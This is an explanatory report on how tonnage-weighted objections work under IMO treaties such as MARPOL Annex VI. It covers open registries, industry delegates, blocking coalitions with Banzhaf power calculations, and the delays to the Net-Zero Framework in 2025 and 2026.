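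Owners can also move their head offices. Companies in Bermuda and Monaco together owned 85 million dwt at the start of 2025, more than companies in Germany did. It would be odd to replace the count by flag, which favours Liberia, with a count by owner's location that favours Monaco.

The ranking of owners also depends on whether one measures deadweight or value. American companies held 1.9% of the world fleet by deadweight but 7.3% by value, probably because they own many expensive ships that carry little cargo, such as cruise ships. So governments that agreed to use ownership would still have to agree on how to measure it, and their choice would affect how much weight each country had.

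### How an open registry earns its income

A traditional register, such as Britain's, requires at least some national ownership, whereas an open registry depends on fees from foreign owners, who can leave whenever they like. According to Transparency International, open registries typically compete by offering low taxes (often none), light environmental and social regulation, and secrecy about who owns what. The Department for Transport notes that registration fees are commonly based on gross tonnage, so the tonnage that earns a registry its fees also adds weight to its government's objection.

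Some governments run their open registries themselves, as Panama does through its maritime authority, while others use companies. Liberia uses the Liberian Shipping and Corporate Registry, which has 27 offices around the world. The Marshall Islands uses International Registries, Inc. (IRI), a private company based in the United States. Transparency International describes IRI as a contractor that manages the register for the government, but *Big Three* (2026), a trade-press article in The Maritime Executive, calls it the register's owner.

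Registry income can be substantial for a small country. *Influence and transparency at the IMO*, by Psaraftis and Kontovas, cites an estimate that IRI's payments made up about 10% of the Marshallese government's yearly non-aid revenue. The estimate comes from *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017), a report by the British think tank InfluenceMap.

This income can separate a government's position from what most of its people would want. Suppose IMO adopts a rule that makes ships burn cleaner and more expensive fuel. Owners in Greece or Japan pay for the fuel, and people everywhere breathe slightly cleaner air. A government with a large open registry has little of the cost to bear, but if it accepts the rule while a rival flag objects, some owners may move to the rival and take their fees with them. It then has a financial reason to object even if its residents would be better off under the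 rule. (Residents benefit from the fees too, through public spending, so the government is not necessarily betraying them. But its interest is that of a seller of registrations, and the objection rule gives it the weight of a great shipping nation.)

Defenders can reply that the count works because of this dependence on fees. A registry that ignored its customers would lose them, so Greek and Japanese owners have a say through Liberia or Panama even though their own governments have small registers. The Maritime Executive's article, written by an executive of a marine services company, describes Liberia's registry as "commercially run, owner-focused" and attributes part of its growth to this approach.

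This is a fair answer to the charge that tonnage ignores owners, but owners disagree with one another. InfluenceMap found that Maersk, the Danish container line, appeared to support ambitious climate action while the International Chamber of Shipping, a global association of shipowners, led the opposition. Psaraftis and Kontovas recount that in 2019 more than 100 shipping companies, many of them Greek, signed an open letter in favour of speed limits for ships, and that Maersk opposed the limits. A register cannot split its tonnage between owners who disagree. If Liberia objects to an amendment, all of its nearly 300 million GT counts towards defeating the amendment, including the ships of owners who wanted it.

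If registries do faithfully represent shipowners' interests, though, the tonnage count gives private companies influence over a public treaty through governments that depend on their business. Critics who care about seafarers or the climate would see that influence as the problem.

Critics have a weaker case when they suggest that large open registries look after their ships badly. The International Chamber of Shipping grades flag states on 19 criteria, including port inspection records and treaty ratification. The five largest open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one negative mark, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026).

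The Chamber represents the registries' customers and chooses the criteria, so its table is not independent evidence. The Paris port-inspection agreement's ranking comes from the governments that inspect the ships. Panama was on its middle "grey" list in 2025 but has since returned to the top "white" list, where Liberia and the Marshall Islands already were. A good record shows that a flag applies the existing rules properly, but it is much weaker evidence that the same government should be able to stop others from adopting new ones.

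### Registry companies and industry staff in delegations

Companies also take part in IMO meetings directly, because a government may appoint anyone to its delegation. DeSmog's *UN Shipping Climate Talks ‘Captured’ by Industry* (2017) reports that InfluenceMap examined delegate lists, submissions and outcomes, and found that 31 of 100 member states had business representatives in their delegations at what was then the latest session of MEPC.

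Transparency International looked at the July 2017 session as part of a wider review, for which it read documents, consulted more than 20 people from government, business and civil society, and sent IMO a questionnaire. Eight of the 12 Marshall Islands representatives worked for IRI. Brazil brought five advisers from Vale, a mining company with large shipping interests.

States without open registries also include shipping industry representatives in their delegations. In the participant list for the April 2018 session, Psaraftis and Kontovas counted four members of the Union of Greek Shipowners among Greece's 10 delegates, seven people from the Japanese shipowners' association among Japan's 45, and six from Danish Shipping and Maersk among Denmark's 24. Weighting states by ownership would therefore not remove companies from delegations. Such lists may also understate industry's presence,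 since a shipping company's employee can be listed under a national chamber of shipping.

InfluenceMap took its findings as proof that the industry had captured the regulatory process. Its evidence doesn't establish this, because a delegate list shows who had access to the meeting, but a government may have held the same position before it invited the company. Psaraftis and Kontovas, who also drew on more than 10,000 submissions to IMO since 2010, found no evidence of a coordinated attempt to slow action on emissions, and blamed political disputes between governments for most of the delay. They thought InfluenceMap's scoring was simplistic, because a government could lose points for raising a technical or safety concern about an efficiency standard. They agreed that IMO's rules on representation were too lax, and they called their own conclusions conjectures.

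InfluenceMap also wrote that IMO appeared to be the only UN agency to allow such extensive corporate representation. Its later analysis of a UN aviation committee makes that doubtful. At least 16 industry representatives attended the committee's 2022 meeting as members of national delegations, according to The Guardian's *Revealed*.

*Breaking Through* (Prehn, 2025) instead argues that the most influential person in a contentious IMO negotiation is the chair, who decides which options to put to the meeting and when. Prehn had attended IMO meetings for years as an industry delegate, and he studied three environmental negotiations through observation, interviews and documents. He does confirm that registry companies usually staff the delegations of Liberia and the Marshall Islands. He says that company representatives in other delegations seldom speak in the full meeting but can represent their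 state in working groups.

If he is right, company delegates have less influence over the text of an amendment than one would expect from the numbers. But the chair's influence ends when the amendment is adopted. During the objection period, each government decides whether to send IMO an objection, and the chair cannot change how much tonnage that objection counts for.

For the same reason, a register's tonnage matters even if its delegation says little. Psaraftis and Kontovas describe a second study, in which InfluenceMap measured submissions, speaking time and delegation size over four MEPC meetings. It found that Japan, South Korea, Denmark, China and Germany were the most active, while Panama and Liberia were not particularly active. InfluenceMap also accused Japan of using its economic influence over open registries such as Panama to resist ambitious climate policy. A government with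 such influence over a large register could gain far more weight in the tonnage count than its own register provides.

However, a registry company cannot object by itself, because the treaties require the objection to come from the party. Someone in the government must at least agree to send it. Delegate lists do not show who advises ministers on that decision, so the evidence on corporate influence is thinnest at the stage where tonnage counts.

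### Interests that have no tonnage

Even a perfect record of ownership would leave out most of the people shipping affects. A tanker of more than 100,000 GT adds to its flag state's weight wherever it sails. If it runs aground, the country whose beaches it fouls has only as much say over tanker rules as its own register gives it. States also get no weight for supplying seafarers. The Philippines, one of the main suppliers of crews, was not among the 35 largest flags at the start of 2025, so it had less than 0.3% of the world's deadweight. The old safety committee set aside some seats with crew-supplying states in mind, but the tonnage count has no similar provision.

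These groups are also less well represented in the debates before adoption. At the most recent meetings of IMO's five committees in 2018, Transparency International counted 312 people from trade associations, 101 from labour organisations and 64 from civil society, all of them observers without a vote. Aoife O'Leary, a climate campaigner quoted in Climate Home News' *Dozens of oil & industry lobbyists attended secretive shipping emissions talks*, said too few climate-vulnerable countries took part because they lacked the resources, while industry representatives overloaded other delegations.

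The usual answer is that the state count protects governments with few ships, and it does protect them against amendments they dislike. If IMO tried to loosen the rules on oil discharges, one-third of the parties to the annex concerned could defeat the change even if none of them had any ships.

But coastal states more often need a rule to take effect than to be blocked. If 90 governments want stricter standards and objectors hold half the world's tonnage, the 90 cannot use the state count to override them, because it can only block a rule. They can then only enforce stricter rules in their own ports, which does not affect ships that pass their coasts without stopping.

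However, governments with small fleets might not vote for stricter rules even if tonnage carried no weight. Prehn found that most states at IMO were mainly concerned that regulation should not disrupt trade. A government that depends on cheap imports may side with shipowners even if its beaches are at risk. There is also no agreed way to measure exposure to harm. Length of coastline, number of seafarers and volume of trade would each favour different states, and none measures how much people would suffer if a particular amendment failed.

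### Changing flag

A state's tonnage can change in months, much faster than its population or territory. In the year to November 2025, Hong Kong's register lost 13.7% of its gross tonnage and Singapore's grew by 24.9%, according to Lloyd's List. Much of this was tonnage moving from Hong Kong to Singapore, as owners sought to avoid planned US port fees that would have applied to Hong Kong-flagged ships. Hong Kong lost roughly 18 million GT, about 1% of the world fleet.

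Panama had a similar experience in 2026. Its Supreme Court cancelled a Hong Kong company's concession to run two ports at the ends of the canal, and Chinese authorities then sharply increased inspections and detentions of Panamanian ships. Owners moved away, and the register lost about 5% of its tonnage, according to the Maritime Executive. In both cases a large trading power reduced another register's weight in the objection count, apparently without considering the count.

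One company caused most of the fall in Britain's registered tonnage between 2018 and 2019 by changing its fleet's flag, according to the Department for Transport. The Cook Islands' tonnage grew by about 140% in 2024, partly because ships registered there to evade sanctions on Iranian oil. By May 2025, about 3% of the world's gross tonnage was under sanctions aimed at such fleets, according to UNCTAD. Some of these ships sail under fake registries, so they add nothing to any party's tonnage. But they arguably still count as part of the "world's merchant fleet", which would slightly raise the tonnage objectors need.

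Owners could in principle use this freedom to defeat an amendment. An owner who moves a ship from an accepting flag to an objecting one to gain the exemption also brings the objectors closer to 50%. A lot of tonnage could move during an objection period, and the treaties set no date for measuring the fleets. In the cases above, however, owners moved because of port fees, detentions and sanctions. To defeat an amendment, owners would have to coordinate the move of a very large amount of tonnage, unless the objectors were already close to the threshold.

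When a ship joins a register, that government takes on a flag state's legal duties towards it. This justifies counting tonnage by flag rather than by owner, because the vote goes to the state with legal responsibility for the ship. But it doesn't justify letting a government use the tonnage of a ship it registered last month, and may lose next month, to settle a rule that will bind other states for decades. Averaging tonnage over several years would solve part of this problem, but would make the count less current.

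### Sovereign equality

Some critics would reject any weighting, whether by flag or by owner. The UN Charter bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members, and IMO gives every member one vote. On this view a treaty is an agreement between equals, so one party's refusal should not count for more than another's. Tonnage weighting creates large differences between states. On UNCTAD's deadweight figures for 2025, Liberia's register was more than 60 times the size of the Netherlands', and many states have almost no ships.

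A first reply is that every party accepted the objection rule when it joined. Sovereign states may agree to unequal procedures, and they do. But a government that joined MARPOL decades after 1973 had to take the rule as it stood. It also has little prospect of changing the rule, which is in the articles, because the large registers that benefit from the rule can help to block an amendment to the articles by not accepting it.

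A better reply is that sovereignty is mainly meant to protect a state from being bound without its consent, and the exemption for objectors gives every party that protection, whatever the size of its fleet. Under equal voting, a majority could still bind the minority if there were no right to opt out.

Defenders of equal votes can answer that sovereignty also includes the freedom to make agreements. When states with large registers defeat an amendment, they deny the other parties that freedom under the treaty. The others could still negotiate a separate treaty, but they would have to begin ratification again, and the new treaty would probably cover fewer ships.

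Equal votes would also do little for the people the tonnage count leaves out. They would give the Marshall Islands as much say as Indonesia, which has thousands of times as many seafarers, fishermen and coastal residents to protect. The case for equal votes rests on respect for sovereignty, which is also why, as Transparency International observes, the UN system does not control whom governments appoint as delegates. A critic who rejects the tonnage count on that principle will find it hard to deny that the Marshall Islands may send eight employees of its registry company to speak for it.

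## Which states can block an amendment

Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands and Singapore can together defeat an amendment to MARPOL Annex VI on tonnage alone. The four hold 50.8% of the world's gross tonnage, just over the half they need, and no three governments hold enough. China can replace either the Marshall Islands or Singapore, but only if Hong Kong's ships count as Chinese.

### The ten largest registers

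The figures below are for 1 January 2026 and come from the data company IHS Markit. ANAVE, the Spanish shipowners' association, published them in *Merchant Marine & Maritime Transport 2025/2026* (2026). The world fleet was 1,628.3 million GT, so objectors would need about 814.2 million GT.

| Register | Million GT | Share of world gross tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 285.0 | 17.5% |
| Panama | 225.0 | 13.8% |
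| Marshall Islands | 186.3 | 11.4% |
| Singapore | 130.4 | 8.0% |
| Hong Kong | 112.0 | 6.9% |
| Malta | 87.3 | 5.4% |
| China (without Hong Kong) | 69.9 | 4.3% |
| Bahamas | 52.1 | 3.2% |
| Japan | 34.0 | 2.1% |
| Greece | 31.7 | 1.9% |

These ten registers hold about three-quarters of the world's gross tonnage. Panama has more ships than Liberia (7,119 against 5,456), but its ships are smaller on average and their total tonnage is lower, so its objection counts for less.

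Some of the most powerful states have very little weight when objections are counted by tonnage. The United States and India are not among the 19 largest registers that ANAVE lists. The smallest of those, Italy's, has 12.1 million GT, so the United States and India each have at most about 0.7% of the world fleet.

### Whose ships are Hong Kong's?

Hong Kong has the fifth largest ship register but cannot object to an amendment, because it is not a party to MARPOL. It is an associate member of IMO. In a letter to IMO, the British government reported that China had agreed to let Hong Kong keep that status after the 1997 handover (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Hong Kong localisation of shipping legislation*, 1987).

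The party is China, whose acceptance of Annex VI has covered Hong Kong since March 2008, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry *Protocol of 1997 to amend the International Convention*. But MARPOL does not define a party's merchant fleet, so it is unclear from the text whether Hong Kong's tonnage would count toward a Chinese objection.

IMO's figures suggest that Hong Kong's tonnage would count. IMO puts the parties to Annex VI at over 97% of world tonnage, which must include Hong Kong's 6.9%, because the parties could hold no more than about 93% without it.

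IMO's treaty on ships' ballast water provides similar evidence. When China extended the treaty to Hong Kong, the share of world tonnage it covered rose from 81.83% to 90.98%, according to Maritime Risk International's *Invasive treaty*. These figures measure coverage rather than objections, but it would be odd for IMO to count Hong Kong's ships as part of China's fleet for one purpose but not the other.

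China and Hong Kong together have 181.9 million GT, or 11.2% of the world fleet, slightly less than the Marshall Islands. If Hong Kong's ships were not treated as China's, no government could count them toward an objection, just as none can count the ships of states outside the treaty.

The same question arises for Britain on a smaller scale. Its acceptance of Annex VI extends to the Isle of Man, Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and several other territories. According to the Department for Transport, the combined British group would rank tenth in the world, and Britain's own register makes up only 22% of the group's gross tonnage.

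### The smallest blocking coalitions

The three largest registers together hold 42.8% of the tonnage, so a blocking coalition needs at least four governments. The table shows the main combinations, with Hong Kong's tonnage counted both ways.

| Objecting governments | With Hong Kong in China's fleet | Without Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia, Panama, Marshall Islands | 42.8% | 42.8% |
| Liberia, Panama, Marshall Islands, Singapore | **50.8%** | **50.8%** |
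| Liberia, Panama, Marshall Islands, China | **53.9%** | 47.1% |
| Liberia, Panama, Singapore, China | **50.5%** | 43.6% |
| Liberia, Marshall Islands, Singapore, China | 48.1% | 41.2% |
| Panama, Marshall Islands, Singapore, China, Malta | 49.8% | 42.9% |

(Bold figures are high enough to block an amendment.)

Liberia and Panama can block an amendment with any two of the Marshall Islands, China and Singapore if Hong Kong's tonnage counts as part of China's. If Hong Kong's tonnage is counted separately, the only group of four that can block an amendment is Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands and Singapore.

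Neither Liberia nor Panama is essential to blocking an amendment. Liberia, the Marshall Islands, China and Singapore could block one without Panama if Greece joined them, though they would pass the threshold by only about 1 million GT. Malta, the Bahamas or Japan would give them a larger margin. A coalition without Liberia would need six governments, because the five others with the most tonnage fall short by about 3 million GT.

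The four largest registers together exceed half the world total by about 12.5 million GT, a small margin compared with normal changes in the fleets. Panama's register shrank by roughly that amount during 2025. If those ships had moved to Liberia, the coalition would have lost nothing, but another loss of that size, to Malta or Japan, could now take it below 50%. Many owners also moved ships from Hong Kong to Singapore in 2025. This strengthened coalitions that included Singapore but not China, weakened those that included China but not Singapore, and made no difference to those that included both.

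The choice of data matters about as much. Against the Department for Transport's world total of 1,651 million GT, the four largest registers would still exceed the threshold by about 1 million GT, but Liberia, Panama, Singapore and China would fall about 3 million short. This comparison isn't a proper estimate, because it takes the fleets from one database and the world total from another. Figures for a single register can differ between databases by more than these margins. Lloyd's List put Panama at roughly 255 million GT in November 2025, some 30 million above ANAVE's figure for two months later.

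Of the three coalitions of four, only that of Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands and China exceeds the threshold by a wide margin (64 million GT), and this depends on including Hong Kong's tonnage. For the other two, IMO's choice of database and counting date could decide whether the amendment fails.

### Coalitions without the three largest registers

Blocking an amendment on tonnage is very difficult without Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. The next 15 governments in ANAVE's ranking, from China and Singapore down to Italy, together hold 42.6% of the world fleet if Hong Kong counts with China, slightly less than those three combined.

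Those 15 governments would need another 121 million GT from registers no larger than Italy's. Counting all of Britain's territories would add perhaps 18 million. The rest would take about nine more governments even if each had a fleet as large as Italy's, and most have much smaller ones. A coalition of this kind would need at least about 25 governments, including China, Japan, Russia, Greece and South Korea.

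The states of the European Union could not come close to blocking an amendment on their own. ANAVE gives 261.8 million GT for the European Economic Area, which also includes Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Iceland and Liechtenstein add very little, so subtracting Norway's 16.3 million leaves about 245 million for the EU, or 15% of the world fleet. Malta accounts for more than a third of the EU total.

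If EU governments objected together, they would rank between Liberia and Panama by tonnage. Even with Liberia and Panama, they would reach only 46.4% and would need the Marshall Islands, Singapore or another large register to join them to block an amendment.

The EU has more influence through the state count. Of its 27 members, 25 are parties to Annex VI (Austria and Hungary are not), so a united EU would supply about two-thirds of the objections needed.

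### Blocking an amendment with almost no ships

IMO's figure of 108 parties to Annex VI is out of date. Costa Rica, Oman, Lebanon, Somalia and Bahrain have since joined, and the Dutch government's treaty database lists 113 parties. ENGINE's *Qatar accedes to MARPOL Annex VI* (2026) reports that Qatar followed in September 2026, with effect from December. That makes 114 parties and raises the number of objections needed from 36 to 38.

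Those 38 objections can come from governments with very small fleets. The 96 parties outside ANAVE's list of the largest registers together hold at most 14.7% of world tonnage, the share left over by the listed registers. The 38 with the smallest fleets can hold at most their proportional share of this, 38/96, or under 6% of the world fleet. Their real share must be far lower, since they include landlocked states such as the Czech Republic, Serbia and Slovakia.

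Thirty-eight governments with very few ships can defeat an amendment just as four governments with half the world's fleet can, but the two groups are not equally hard to organise. Four governments can settle their position in one meeting, though a single refusal may end the attempt. Organising 38 means persuading many more ministries to write to IMO, but if one government drops out, any of the 76 parties outside the group can replace it.

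Recruiting new parties can also help a group that wants to block. Every three new parties raise the threshold by one objection, but each can supply an objection of its own. If all six recent arrivals opposed an amendment, the opposition would gain six objections while needing only two more. Qatar, for one, voted against the draft Net-Zero Framework in April 2025, when it was not yet a party to Annex VI. (All IMO members could take part in that vote.)

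A new party is not always a likely objector. Costa Rica joined with a reservation that substantive amendments take effect there only after its constitutional procedures have approved them. It can therefore stay outside an amendment for a time without objecting, and it does not count towards the 38 objections needed to block it unless IMO treats the reservation itself as an objection.

### Measuring each state's power

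A state's share of tonnage is a poor guide to how often its objection would matter. A state with 8% of the fleet cannot change the result if the other objectors hold 30%, because they fail with or without it, but its objection blocks the amendment if they hold 45%.

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures how often a member turns a losing group into a winning one by joining it. To calculate it, analysts list every possible group of members and identify the winning groups, which are those that reach the threshold. For each member, they count the winning groups that would lose if that member left, in which the member is called "critical". A member's share of the power is its count divided by the sum of all members' counts.

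Suppose only six governments would ever consider objecting: Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, China with Hong Kong, Singapore and Malta. Six governments can form 64 different groups, including the group with no members. Nine of these reach 814.2 million GT:

- all six governments together;
- the five groups of five that include Liberia;
- Liberia and Panama with any two of the Marshall Islands, China and Singapore, which makes three groups of four.

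Liberia is critical in all nine groups, because the other five governments together reach only 49.8%. Malta is critical only in the group of five without Panama, which has 870.9 million GT and would fall below the threshold, to 783.6 million, if Malta left.

| Government | Share of the six fleets | Winning groups in which it is critical | Banzhaf share | Banzhaf share without Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
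| Liberia | 26.0% | 9 | 28.1% | 25% |
| Panama | 20.5% | 7 | 21.9% | 25% |
| Marshall Islands | 17.0% | 5 | 15.6% | 25% |
| China with Hong Kong | 16.6% | 5 | 15.6% | 5% |
| Singapore | 11.9% | 5 | 15.6% | 15% |
| Malta | 8.0% | 1 | 3.1% | 5% |

Singapore has only 70% of the Marshall Islands' tonnage but the same power to block an amendment, because either state can complete the same kinds of coalition. Malta has two-thirds of Singapore's tonnage but only a fifth of its blocking power.

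The last column repeats the calculation with Hong Kong's ships removed from China's fleet. China's share of the power falls by about two-thirds, to the same level as Malta's. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands become equally powerful, because every winning group must include all three. The treaty leaves open whether Hong Kong's ships count as China's, and the answer affects China's position more than years of growth in its register could.

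The example exaggerates Liberia's power because it leaves out the other parties. The other five governments in it could block an amendment without Liberia if almost any state with a few million GT joined them. A power index calculated for all 114 parties would give Liberia a large share of the power but no veto.

The index also treats all coalitions as equally likely, a limitation that a longer list of states would not fix. This amounts to assuming that each government has an independent 50% chance of objecting. With six governments, the amendment would then fail nine times in 64, or about 14% of the time. If each government had a 10% chance of objecting instead, it would fail about once in 3,500 times.

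Governments also follow allies and avoid rivals, which can change the ranking. Suppose that China and the Marshall Islands would never object to the same amendment. Four of the nine winning groups remain, and all four contain Liberia, Panama and Singapore. Those three now have 25% of the power each, while China and the Marshall Islands have 12.5% each and Malta has none. Singapore becomes as powerful as Liberia, although its fleet is no larger than before. The index therefore helps identify which states the objection threshold favours, but predicting who will block a particular amendment also requires knowing what each government wants.

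### How power has moved

The objection rule has kept the same wording since the 1970s, but the fleets it counts have changed greatly. The FCO's *Merchant Fleets of Leading 15 States as at 31 December 1986* (1987) gives IMO's figures from about a dozen years after governments wrote the rule. Liberia and Panama already had the two largest fleets, with 51.2 and 42.7 million tons. But Japan's fleet was 72% the size of Liberia's, and the Greek and Soviet fleets were each about half the size of Liberia's. The Marshall Islands and Singapore were not among the top 15.

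By 2026, Japan's register was 12% of the size of Liberia's, Greece's was 11% and Russia's was 5%. The Marshall Islands had reached 65% and Singapore 46%. (The older figures use gross register tons, an earlier measure, so it is safer to compare the fleets' relative sizes than their tonnages.)

If the world fleet of 1986 was about 400 million tons, a little below the 451 million that ANAVE gives for the start of 1995, half would have been 200 million. The smallest blocking coalition would then have had six members: Liberia, Panama, Japan, Greece, the Soviet Union and Britain, with about 204 million tons between them. There were probably few technical rules that all six would have wanted to defeat. The smallest coalition today has four members, and the two largest are still Liberia and Panama.

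Britain's place in that group depended on its territories, including Hong Kong. Its own register had 8.6 million tons, but Hong Kong and its other territories brought the total to 22.7 million, more than the United States had. When China took over Hong Kong in 1997, the tonnage registered there counted toward China's total instead of Britain's, although the ships had not changed register.

Commercial changes have been just as important. Liberia's tonnage grew by 54.9% in the five years to 2026, and it overtook Panama only about three years ago. Governments that accepted the tonnage count in the 1970s could not have known which states would benefit from it fifty years later. Their agreement is evidence that they accepted giving large fleets more weight, but not that they wanted the present four states to have this power.

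### Blocking an amendment by silence

Under explicit acceptance, 39 of the 114 parties could block an amendment by doing nothing. The accepting parties must also hold at least half of world tonnage, which gives states with large ship registers more power to block.

On the tonnage side, let *p* be the percentage of the world fleet that the parties hold, and *s* the percentage held by parties that stay silent. The accepting parties hold *p* − *s*, and the amendment fails if that is less than 50. So it fails whenever

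*s* > *p* − 50.

The parties to Annex VI hold about 97% of world tonnage (*p* ≈ 97). Under explicit acceptance, parties with more than about 47% of world tonnage can therefore block an amendment by staying silent. Under tacit acceptance, objectors need 50% of world tonnage to block it on tonnage grounds.

Three percentage points sound unimportant, but several combinations of large registers fall between the two thresholds. With Hong Kong in China's fleet, three groups of four governments can block an amendment by objecting. Six can block one by staying silent. The additional groups are:

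- Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands and Malta, with 48.1%;
- Liberia, the Marshall Islands, China and Singapore, also with 48.1%;
- Liberia, Panama, China and Malta, with 47.9%.

The last of these is the least certain, because IMO gives the parties' share only as "over 97%". If the share were 98%, silent governments would need more than 48%, and this group would fall just short.

Malta gains the most from the change. In the six-government example, its share of the Banzhaf index rises from 3% to 7%, close to its share of the tonnage. Liberia loses its veto, because the other five can now stop an amendment without it. Singapore becomes less important to the other large registers, since Malta can sometimes take its place.

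The effect would be much greater in a treaty with fewer members. If the parties held 75% of world tonnage, silence by parties with just over 25% would be enough to block an amendment. Liberia and Panama together hold 31.3%, so if both were members, those two alone could block an amendment by staying silent.

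## Whether the threshold changes outcomes

Four governments with large registers have enough tonnage to defeat an amendment, yet no SOLAS or MARPOL amendment is known to have failed on either the tonnage count or the state count. A minor technical amendment might have failed without much notice, but the defeat of an important one would be well known in the industry.

One explanation is that the threshold has little effect. IMO's committees try to reach consensus before adopting amendments, so they would rarely adopt a text that the largest flag states strongly opposed. BIMCO, a large association of shipowners, writes in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that changes to MARPOL are a standard agenda item and usually uncontentious, and that the committee always adopts them under tacit acceptance. If consensus already filters out the amendments that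 large flag states would reject, governments would behave in much the same way without a threshold.

The other explanation is that governments look for consensus partly because of the threshold. A committee gains little by adopting a text that will fail during the objection period, so supporters have to consider who might object and what would satisfy them. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) partly explains the most important recent dispute this way. According to the article, supporters risked winning the vote without "sufficient authority", and countries with more than half of registered tonnage could then have overturned the result by objecting in writing.

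The lack of defeated amendments is consistent with a threshold that deters perfectly and with one that doesn't matter. Better evidence would be governments that changed what they did because of the threshold, for example by fighting over the acceptance procedure or by making concessions to large flag states that they refused to other opponents.

### Opposition that fell short

In March 1992 MEPC adopted rules requiring double hulls on oil tankers. The United States already had its own double-hull law, passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and it notified IMO that the main new regulations would not bind it without its express approval. Such a notice is not an objection, and the rules entered into force for other parties in July 1993.

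The committee was more openly divided in July 2011, when it voted 49 to 5 to adopt energy-efficiency standards for new ships, the first mandatory climate rules in MARPOL Annex VI. Brazil, Chile, China, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia voted against. Objections from all five would still have fallen far short of both the required number of states and half of the world's tonnage. The standards entered into force in January 2013.

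Neither case tested the threshold. The Net-Zero Framework is a better test because its opponents eventually included the governments with the two largest ship registers.

### The Net-Zero Framework in 2025

The framework would add a chapter to MARPOL Annex VI that limits greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy from ships' fuel, with two sets of limits that tighten over time. Owners whose ships exceeded the limits would have to buy "remedial units", and the proceeds would go into a fund that rewards the cleanest fuels and helps developing countries.

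MEPC approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, according to gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year*. *Extraordinary IMO MEPC Meeting Fails to Adopt Net Zero Framework* (2025), from the engine makers' association CIMAC, reports that 103 countries took part, which leaves 24 abstentions. The United States did not attend. Approval only cleared the text for circulation, so that the committee could adopt it at an extraordinary session in October.

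Adoption would need the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and 80% of the votes cast in April were in favour. Governments that are not parties to Annex VI could vote in April but not on adoption, so the share among the parties alone may have been different.

BIMCO nevertheless thought the support "less than impressive", because many states that had held strong views abstained. In an adoption vote among the same governments, the framework would have missed the required two-thirds majority if 11 of its April supporters had switched to voting against it, or if 16 of the 24 abstainers had voted against it.

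In the following months the United States campaigned against the framework and threatened its supporters with tariffs and port charges. By the time the extraordinary session opened in London on 14 October, several governments were less willing to commit.

### The vote that never took place

During the session, some delegations proposed requiring explicit acceptance, so that the framework would take effect only after enough parties had formally accepted it. Many governments supported the proposal, while others insisted that the committee use tacit acceptance, as it always had. Bureau Veritas, a classification society, wrote that the challenge to tacit acceptance made the divide among delegates clear.

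The choice greatly affected the framework's prospects. Annex VI had about 108 parties, so under explicit acceptance, 72 would have had to accept the framework. Opponents could have kept it out of force by withholding acceptance, without having to object. Only 63 governments had voted for it in April, when a vote required no new legislation or formal commitment. Even if all 63 had been parties and had accepted promptly, nine more parties would have had to accept.

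Explicit acceptance would also have disrupted the timetable in the text. The drafters had set fixed dates on the assumption that the framework would enter into force 16 months after adoption. With no deadline for acceptance, some requirements might have become law after their start dates had passed, a risk that BIMCO said it could not rule out.

A drafting group prepared wording for both procedures, according to the *MEPC ES 2 Meeting Summary* from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's register. The committee was due to vote on the procedure and then on the framework, as Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* reports, but it voted on neither.

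On the last day, 17 October, Brazil asked for a roll-call vote on adoption. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn the session for a year, taking up an earlier suggestion from Singapore. According to *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*, by the environmental group Seas At Risk, IMO's legal staff told the confused meeting that a procedural motion had to be decided first. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent.

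Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn needed more support than defeating the framework would have. Adjournment required a simple majority of the votes cast, whereas slightly more than a third of the votes would have prevented adoption. The opponents may have chosen the harder route because they expected some governments to vote for a delay but not for rejection. The motion was also open to governments that were not parties to Annex VI. The 127 delegations that voted or abstained outnumbered the parties, so at least a dozen of them could not have voted on adoption or objected afterwards.

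### Partial recovery and a second delay

By the committee's next regular session, in April and May 2026, the framework had regained some support. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net-Zero Framework* (2026) puts the number of states supporting it at 55 to 59, depending on the report. That is more than the 49 that voted against the delay, but fewer than the 63 that supported the framework in April 2025.

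Campaigners quoted in Il Nautilus' *Shipping* (2026) claimed that most IMO members had shown support. That is true only of the governments that spoke. IMO has 176 members, and nearly 100 governments spoke, according to Marine Link's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026). The International Chamber of Shipping, which favoured a global rule, said that many states still could not adopt one without further changes.

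Liberia, Panama and Argentina had proposed a version without the fund. The Maritime Executive's *Liberia Tables a Pragmatic Net Zero Proposal for the IMO* reports that Saudi Arabia and other Gulf countries supported it. The committee agreed to keep such alternatives under discussion and scheduled more talks.

*IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the framework also survived negotiations in September largely intact, despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers. In November a working group closed without an agreed text. Most of the states that spoke still wanted the original design, including the fund, according to a University College London (UCL) summary cited in *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (Ship & Bunker, 2026).

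When MEPC met again on 30 November, its chair, Harry Conway of Liberia, proposed spending the whole week on negotiations. Delegates agreed unanimously, according to Il Nautilus' *Regole globali sul carbonio nel trasporto marittimo* (2026). They gave up the day they had set aside for resuming the adjourned session, so they did not vote on adoption.

By 3 December a weaker text had emerged, and the committee approved it in its closing plenary as an outline for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the main changes. A single set of emissions limits would at first replace the two sets, then split into two at an unspecified later date. Companies that missed the limits could invest in projects to decarbonise shipping instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return. The measures would start in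 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

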